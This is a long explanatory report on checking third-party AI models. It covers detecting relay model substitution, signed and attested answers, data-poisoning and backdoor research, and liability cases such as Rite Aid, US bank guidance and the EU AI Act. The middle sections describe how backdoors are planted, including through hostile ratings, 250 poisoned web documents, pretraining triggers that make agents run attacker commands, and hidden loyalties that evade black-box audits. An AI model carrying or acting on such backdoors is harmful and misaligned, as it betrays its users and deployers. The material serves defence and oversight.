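The study also found problems that testing the models' answers would miss. Four relays returned requests to use software tools even though the customer had switched tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At GPT-6 Astra's official price of $10 per million input tokens, that would add 4 to 60 cents to each request. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden prompt, which might also change the model's behaviour, or from false accounting. Wu and colleagues could not tell which from outside, but they found that one relay charged for the extra tokens.

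### When no trusted reference exists

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the genuine weights, so they work only for open models. For a closed model, KBF uses the supplier's official API as the reference, so it can check a relay but not the supplier itself.

The official service can also change after the tester has recorded its answers. Fang and colleagues found that all 16 models stayed consistent with their stored answers for seven weeks. After nine weeks, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had drifted, and the researchers reproduced the change on the official API. They retested 11 models after about six months, and the answers from one, GLM-5, differed from the stored ones 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. A tester who compared a relay with the old answers might have blamed the relay for a change made by the model's developer.

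A deployer can instead compare the service's answers with ones saved at validation, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This test detects later changes, but not whether the service was the advertised model to begin with. If a relay has used the same substitute since the first day, the service will pass every time.

### What outside tests cannot settle

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on three "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that resell well-known models. The paper cautions that passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled. If a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a test with 200 requests has only a 2% chance of including such a case. A backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know may never appear.

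A host may also try to defeat the test. Fang and colleagues make their questions easy to replace and reword, but concede that a relay that recognised them perfectly could forward them to the genuine model. They also cite GhostPrint, a project that fine-tuned a cheaper model to imitate the answers that identify a more expensive one. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a host that knows exactly how it works.

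A test that finds a difference seldom reveals the cause. Lower accuracy could result from a substitute model, a hidden instruction, heavy quantisation or an old answer that the relay had stored and reused, and the customer would want a different remedy in each case. The answers can't show whether a relay keeps copies of its customers' conversations. They may give a strong hint about which open model a product is built on, as Composer 2's customers wanted to know, but they don't prove it.

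### Signed answers and attested hardware

Suppliers could settle some of these questions by providing evidence with each answer. Under a signature scheme, the model's provider attaches a cryptographic code that depends on the request, the answer and the model's version. If a relay alters any of these, or substitutes another model's answer, the code no longer matches, and the customer's software can reject the answer if it has the provider's genuine public key. The scheme would not expose a provider that substitutes a model itself, because the provider could sign a false version number.

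In hardware attestation, a processor measures the software loaded into a protected area, called an enclave, and signs the result. If the measurement includes the model's weights, a customer can check that the weights match the version that somebody evaluated, without seeing them. Wu and colleagues describe AEGIS, which puts a relay's forwarding software in an enclave that the customer's program checks before sending any text. They warn that the protection from signed and attested answers depends on what the signature covers and whom the customer trusts to issue it. If the system prompt or the routing rules are outside the enclave, the operator can change them without changing the measurement.

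Some researchers have tried to avoid trusting hardware by having the host prove mathematically that it ran the right model. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model is about 1,000 times larger and makes a separate prediction for every token.

Signatures require far fewer resources and would be a sensible start for providers whose models reach customers through relays. Customers cannot introduce any of these schemes alone, because each needs the cooperation of the provider or the relay. If every answer carried a reliable version identifier, a deployer could rerun its validation tests as soon as the identifier changed. Until such identifiers are available, the deployer has to sample the service regularly and may not notice if a relay changes models between samples.

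## Attackers who supply part of the training data

A signature can show that an answer came from the advertised model, but it can't show whether anyone tampered with the model's training data. In data poisoning, an attacker places examples in training data to change what a model learns. The attacker only needs a way to supply some of the text or ratings used in training, not access to the developer's computers. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

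### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames the chatbot's offensive messages on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability that the company did not name. Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had overlooked this kind of attack. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive messages of its own. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

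A bot can repeat a user's sentence without learning anything. The messages that Tay generated itself suggest that users' text was influencing later replies, but Microsoft did not say whether Tay drew on the current conversation, a store of earlier messages or retrained weights. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can quickly steer a public chatbot, but weak evidence about the risks of retraining.

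### Ratings from a hostile user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes the model's weights. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the answers, but cannot write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker words requests so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then rates that answer highly. If the provider trains on the ratings, the model may give the false answer to other people who ask a normal question. OpenAI's April 2025 update had already shown that users' ratings can make a model worse even when nobody intends it.

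The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which came from the simulated attacker.

| What the attacker promoted | Bad answers, multiple choice | Bad answers, open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51–65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

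When asked open questions, which are closer to normal use, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. The researchers got false answers to 16% of open questions, but only in a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings. The result for insecure code is more worrying because the model had already learned the insecure pattern, so the ratings only had to make it more likely. Users may also keep such code because it works, as the invented Cursor user did with the login page. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a provider that checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

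The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. For the false news, 100 hostile ratings had a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time.

These results depend on how the provider trains. Hillel and colleagues assumed that it uses ratings directly, without removing suspicious ones or limiting how many come from one person, but OpenAI combined its thumbs-up signal with several others. With a second training method, DPO, the researchers report figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, although they describe the effects as comparable. They could not test the safeguards of commercial services. The study shows that one user's ratings could affect everyone, but it does not show that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

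### 250 documents

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer because an attacker would need to supply more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers do need more text to poison larger models.

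The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and the team could measure it without further training.

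The researchers measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and considered the attack successful if the rise exceeded 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. At the 0.1% share that earlier studies had assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model.

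When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, probably because the trigger almost never appears in clean text, so training on clean text does little to weaken the response.

Poison that makes a model worse in general follows a different rule. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on data with a share *ε* of corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly fit

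Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the length of training. The simplest theory gives *a* = 2, in which case cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, but the damage still shrank as the share fell. Adding clean data therefore protects a model's general quality much better than it protects against a backdoor.

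Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. They also did not establish whether backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour require more poisoned data.

### What later tests found

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment, which found that the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the training data could persist through later training for three of four attack goals. The exception was getting the model to obey harmful requests.

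Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the largest agent, with four billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

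A much smaller set of 2,500 poisoned documents had little effect: the largest agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts. These documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that had reliably produced gibberish contained. This suggests that complicated behaviour needs more poisoned text. But the smaller set was tested in a single training run, with a rare string as the trigger, and that trigger had worked for only about 10% of prompts even with the full set. Nobody yet knows how few documents the ordinary-text trigger would need.

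An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in a web page's public comments would get through. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages rather than posting them. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the developer's filters:

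0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. But the estimate combines two different kinds of text, since their comments averaged 38 words and the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens. They also found that having a model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do, removes gibberish attacks but leaves about two-thirds of false claims in place.

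The same study trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Fine-tuning on clean data removed more of this bias from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues instead found that backdoors were strongest in their largest model. The results may differ because the bias had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning could affect it directly, whereas clean examples would rarely activate a backdoor. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

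### When clean data makes poison stronger

Developers usually combine data from many sources and might hope to make the mixture safe by testing each source separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how this can fail. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German.

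The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had produced for other users without the instruction. The model trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without the added lists, produced a rate of at most 4%.

Their explanation is that Michael's name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training tends to link German with the task rather than the name. The clean lists show the same task without Michael or any tendency towards German, so the name is the only way to tell the two groups apart. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and it still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

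A developer that bought the 5,000 lists would have found nothing wrong by reading them or by testing them on their own. The experiment involved small models and a harmless habit, but adding clean data also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% in a test with a different trigger.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

A company that trains a model for someone else controls far more than an attacker who supplies a few documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approved. The bank checks the model on loans it kept out of the training data, much as the bank in the earlier example tested version 3.1.

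In one construction, the firm adds a check for a digital signature that only it can produce. An applicant who has paid the firm changes a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the application contains a valid signature, and the model approves the loan. Every other application gets the same decision it would get without the backdoor, so no efficient method of submitting test applications and reading the decisions would reveal the backdoor to the bank.

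The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A bank that could read the weights might find the signature check, but it could not create an application that triggers it.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that makes its decision from the sign of

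Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))

where *x* is the application and ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is a weighted sum of its details. An honest trainer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ at random and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. The dishonest firm draws numbers that look random but have a hidden pattern: for a secret vector *k*, every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an application shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The whole sum changes sign, and a rejection becomes an approval.

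To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that relies on a different problem, called planted clique, for another simple network.

In November 2026 Anthropic published new results on lattice problems, including a quantum attack on certain module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either kind. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not undermine it. CIRG adds that other results Anthropic released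 strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, so the assumption behind the backdoor now looks slightly safer. The attack is far from practical even for the structured lattices in current standards, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it does not break lattice-based cryptography.

The theorem rules out an efficient test for backdoors that works on every model, but it does not show that anyone has planted a backdoor in a commercial language model. The construction that withstands inspection of the weights applies only to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights stay random. Nobody has shown whether such a backdoor would survive the training used for large models.

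Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several remedies. The bank could require the firm to prove mathematically that it followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers the bank supplied. Such a proof takes a lot of computation, and it does not help if the bank hired the firm because it had no procedure of its own. The bank could also add random noise to each application, which disrupts a backdoor that depends on tiny changes. But a firm that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need larger changes. The bank could also train the network further, but the firm can build it so that further training leaves the signature check in place.

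An attacker who can only supply examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the training procedure can learn which inputs count as triggers from the attacker's *m* labelled examples, a defender with *m* similar examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments with four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and was impossible to reconstruct.

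The defender needs the weights and many inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers, and finding the triggers may be the hardest part. A developer that has kept all its training data has the attacker's examples somewhere in it, but a customer with black-box access has neither the examples nor the weights.

### Less time to inspect, and less to inspect

Suppose a provider retrains every five hours on 50,000 rated conversations, 100 of which come from an attacker. One reviewer who reads 60 conversations an hour can check 300 of them, or 0.6%. The chance that the reviewer sees none of the attacker's conversations is 0.994^100, or about 55%. If the provider instead retrained once a week on the same number of conversations, the reviewer could check 2,400 in 40 working hours, and the chance would fall to under 1%. The reviewer would still have to recognise a hostile rating, which may look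 like any other thumbs-up.

An attacker could also spread the 100 ratings over ten cycles, so that each batch contained only ten. Souly and colleagues found that spreading poisoned data more thinly through training made little difference, although nobody seems to have tested this on a model that a provider retrains every few hours. A provider that examined each batch separately could miss a pattern that would be obvious in two days of data.

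The provider's customers are in a weaker position. If the invented bank rents a chatbot that retrains on ratings from all its users, strangers can influence the answers the bank's staff receive, and the bank cannot read those strangers' ratings. Testing the chatbot from outside is a poor substitute for reading them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five auditing methods that used only the model's answers detected a hidden loyalty at most 3.3% of the time in models trained on data that was 3% to 12.5% poisoned.

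### Protecting the data

The same study shows why access to the training data helps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, read the training examples and rated how suspicious each was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3%, one of three. These counts are tiny and do not measure how many poisoned examples the screening missed. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were also up to 20,000 times rarer, so nearly everything a similar filter flagged might not be poisoned.

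Removing good pages by mistake would matter less for web text, because a developer can discard many and still have enough. Missed poison is the bigger problem. If 5,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 90% of them, 500 get through, twice as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. A filter that catches 99% lets through 50, which would probably be too few. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all poison. They also found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison laid out as a conversation, which is easier to spot. Because of the effect that Clarke and colleagues found, a developer should test a small model on the combined data as well as on each source.

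Provenance records show where each document came from and when the developer collected it. They let a developer remove everything from a bad source and identify which checkpoints were trained on it, though they do not stop an attack. Recording only the website is not enough, because a respectable news site may carry comments from anyone. Only 3.4% of the pages that Graf and colleagues examined had comment sections, so a developer would probably lose little by leaving comments out, though some useful discussion would go with them.

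A provider can limit how many ratings it uses from each user. The limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage of all ratings. If one account may supply up to 0.1% of a million ratings, it can supply 1,000, ten times as many as had a measurable effect in the false-news test. With a limit of five per month, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 ratings in a month. A determined attacker could still create 20 accounts, so the provider would also have to look for groups of accounts that praise the same unusual claim. Such limits would discard some honest feedback from the heaviest users, who may know the product best.

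Waiting before using new data gives the provider time to notice a coordinated campaign. If Tay was learning from users' messages, even a one-day delay would have kept most of the abuse out of its training data, because the attack became obvious within 24 hours. But a delay also means training on data from an older version of the model, which Cursor retrains quickly to avoid. It also does little against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used yet.

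Restoring an old checkpoint works well when people notice the damage quickly and know when it began. If a provider that retrains every five hours discovers a month-old backdoor, as many as 144 checkpoints may contain it. Without provenance records, the provider cannot tell which checkpoint was the last clean one. If the poison was in the original web text, there may be no clean checkpoint, and the developer would have to retrain from scratch. The provider also has to keep the bad version out of use. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing on 30 March 2016, five days after apologizing for the chatbot.

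Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do, because no developer can guarantee clean data. A deployer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it as few permissions as possible and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if the deployer has never seen the weights or the training data. They would not stop a poisoned model from writing insecure code that a programmer reads, approves and installs.

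## Who answers for a third-party model: Rite Aid, bank guidance and the EU AI Act

A company that buys a model may know little about how the supplier built it, but the people the model affects usually deal only with the company. US regulators have mostly held the company responsible for the model's results. The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the company and its suppliers.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

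From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in some stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Software from an outside supplier compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a likely match. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, sued Rite Aid in December 2023.

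Rite Aid used two facial recognition suppliers, one after the other. The FTC's complaint (2023) quotes the first supplier's contract, which made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the facial recognition and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. In its alerts, the second supplier described each match as probable and advised discretion. According to the FTC, Rite Aid asked neither supplier for test results. It tried the first system in a few stores before expanding, without measuring the rate of false alerts there. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

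The suppliers had some reason not to promise a level of accuracy, because accuracy depended partly on Rite Aid. Employees often added blurred or badly lit photographs to the watchlist, and a longer list creates more chances for a false match. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, about one innocent shopper in 1,000 would trigger an alert with 1,000 photographs on the list, and about 30 in 1,000 would with 30,000 photographs. A supplier's test on a short list of good photographs would therefore have been poor evidence of how the system would work in Rite Aid's stores, and only Rite Aid could arrange a realistic test.

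The system's behaviour could also change quickly even when the software stayed the same, because employees kept adding photographs. A Rite Aid executive told the supplier that one photograph uploaded earlier that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts".

Rite Aid's records contained strong evidence of errors. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the photograph. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a match to the same photograph in a distant city that one person could not plausibly have caused both. A photograph from a Bronx store produced over 1,000 alerts in about two and a half months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. The second system had a button for reporting a bad match, but employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, so managers could not calculate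 an error rate.

Employees followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a photograph that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Alerts with low confidence scores were significantly more common in stores where Black or Asian people were the largest group. The alerts generally did not show employees the score.

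No court ruled on these allegations. In The HIPAA Journal, Alder quotes Rite Aid as saying it fundamentally disagreed with them and had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores. According to the complaint, one photograph triggered alerts in over 130 stores, a majority of those with the technology, so the number of stores that had it was probably in the low hundreds. The dates and places of the alerts are hard to explain unless the system was often wrong, whether or not the program counts as a pilot.

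### What the court order requires

Rite Aid settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed in February, bans the company from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and any models derived from them. It paid no fine. Retail Dive quotes an FTC spokesperson as saying that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money.

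The order allows Rite Aid to use other biometric systems, and facial recognition once the ban ends, but only under a monitoring programme with these terms:

- **Testing.** Rite Aid must test a system before using it and at least once every 12 months, in conditions that closely match real use. The tests must measure the error rate and any significant differences between demographic groups.
- **Suppliers.** Its contracts must oblige suppliers to provide everything it needs for a yearly risk assessment. That assessment covers how the supplier developed its algorithms and where the training data came from.
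- **Watchlists.** It must review the list at least monthly and remove any photograph linked to two or more errors.
- **Stopping.** It must stop using a system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that errors risk substantial harm and cannot promptly remove that risk.

The monthly review would probably have done the most good in the stores. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of the alerts from the Bronx photograph, but they marked all of those as bad matches, so two such reports would have been enough to remove the photograph.

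The yearly test is a weaker protection against changes by the supplier, who could update the software a month after the test. The testing requirement does not mention updates. Rite Aid would have to adjust its programme for anything it knew, or had reason to know, might materially affect the programme, but it might not know that the software had changed unless the supplier told it.

The FTC did not charge either supplier. The order could still affect suppliers, because a supplier that refused to describe its training data could no longer sell such a system to Rite Aid. But Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so nobody is likely to find out whether suppliers would have agreed to the terms.

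### What US regulators expect of banks

Banks have had more detailed instructions than retailers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that badly underestimated how many investments could fail together. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2.

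The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has a section on third-party products. The agencies accept that a supplier might not give a bank its code, data or methodology, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. They describe sound practice as understanding the model's design, development data and performance, then monitoring the model and comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

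A bank cannot fully understand development data it has never seen, although it can still test the model on its own old loans. SR 11-7 gave more practical advice on this problem than SR 26-2 does. It advised banks without access to a supplier's code to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input, such as an applicant's income, and checking whether the score moves sensibly. It also advised comparing the model with others. SR 26-2 mentions such comparisons as a general option but does not explain how they could make up for missing information from a supplier.

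*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the two documents and covers several of the differences in the table.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Independence of the people who validate | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
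| Suppliers | Should give banks test results and evidence of how they developed the model | May withhold code, data or methods |
| Loss of a supplier's model | Banks should have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Examiners could treat it as a fault | Not a reason for criticism in itself |

SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable, but in a footnote the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. A bank that follows none of the guidance may therefore face no criticism until something goes wrong, and learn only then what its examiner considered unsafe.

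Supporters of the change argue that examiners had applied SR 11-7 too rigidly. Orrick reports complaints that examiners treated it as more prescriptive than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. A small bank with one simple purchased model may learn more from checking its results each quarter than from documenting every design choice. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models had slowed careful use of them, and reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance.

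The same piece criticizes the agencies for removing a framework that fitted generative AI poorly without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges such systems.

For purchased models, the loss of detail may matter more than the lack of enforcement. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a report on a roundtable of banks, technology companies and regulators, found that banks cite detailed guidance as leverage when a supplier refuses to hand over a document. That discussion mainly concerned separate guidance on third parties, issued in 2023 and still in force, but one participant cited the exclusion of generative AI from SR 26-2 as the kind of change that could weaken a bank's position. The invented bank could have shown its supplier the statement in SR 11-7 that suppliers should provide test results, but SR 26-2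 has no such statement.

### The systems that SR 26-2 leaves out

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", though banks may want guidance on them for the same reason. If the hypothetical bank buys a conventional credit model, SR 26-2 applies. If it rents a language model to read applications and write recommendations, it has to decide on controls under its general risk management. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the guidance, the agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

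The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its own examiners. A recent executive order uses the term "super intelligence" for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The framework bases the level of control on the possible consequences of a failure, so a simple program that can move money may need tighter limits than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

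Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may reassess a system after a material change, and may adjust how often it runs checks when it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. This addresses retraining more directly than SR 26-2 does, but the OCC framework creates no requirements for banks.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions that examiners may ask about AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Other officials want firmer rules. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies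 that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

### How the EU divides the duties

Under the EU's AI Act, most of the duty to test a high-risk system falls on its provider, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that identify people remotely by their faces. Three of the Act's articles cover dealings between companies.

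| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Companies in the supply chain of a high-risk system | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs from its suppliers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
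| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the invented bank used a general chatbot to score loan applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that use, including testing and documentation. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large supplier could put that restriction in its standard terms, and the bank would then have to carry out the provider's duties without the supplier's information.

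Written agreements under Article 25 also have limits. The article protects trade secrets and leaves the companies to negotiate how much access is necessary. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

Article 26 requires less testing than the FTC's order. A deployer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The article does not explicitly require a deployer to measure accuracy before using the system. Relying on the provider's tests is efficient if their results hold for each customer, but they did not for Epic's sepsis model.

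If a European chain could lawfully run a watchlist like Rite Aid's, the EU AI Act would require the supplier to test the software and declare its accuracy. The chain would have to monitor how the software is used, and two competent people would generally have to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. That confirmation might have spared the woman whom the software matched with a blonde white suspect. The order against Rite Aid requires a test in realistic conditions, so it would be more likely to reveal that the system as a whole did not work.

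Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep up-to-date documentation for companies that build on the models. It must include information about the models' capabilities and limitations and the type and origin of the training data. A deployer that buys a finished product does not receive this documentation and depends on what the product's maker passes on. Providers of open-source models are mostly exempt from these documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

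The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The date for credit scoring and facial recognition moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment did not delay Article 53, although models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that builds on a newer general-purpose model can therefore already demand documentation from the model's developer, but most companies that use high-risk systems do not yet have duties under Article 26.

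### What developers disclose

Most developers publish little of what a deployer would want to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model or its practices. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

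The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the decline since then may be because the researchers revised the index's indicators and added companies that had never taken part. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

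Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, how people use their models and the models' effects. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A published score may therefore be too high, as with the invented bank's test loans.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Those customers may have pushed them to disclose more, though Amazon also focuses on businesses and scored near the average. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect effort. The index counts only public information, and a large bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will improve disclosure on many of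 these subjects and suggest that governments consider intervening.

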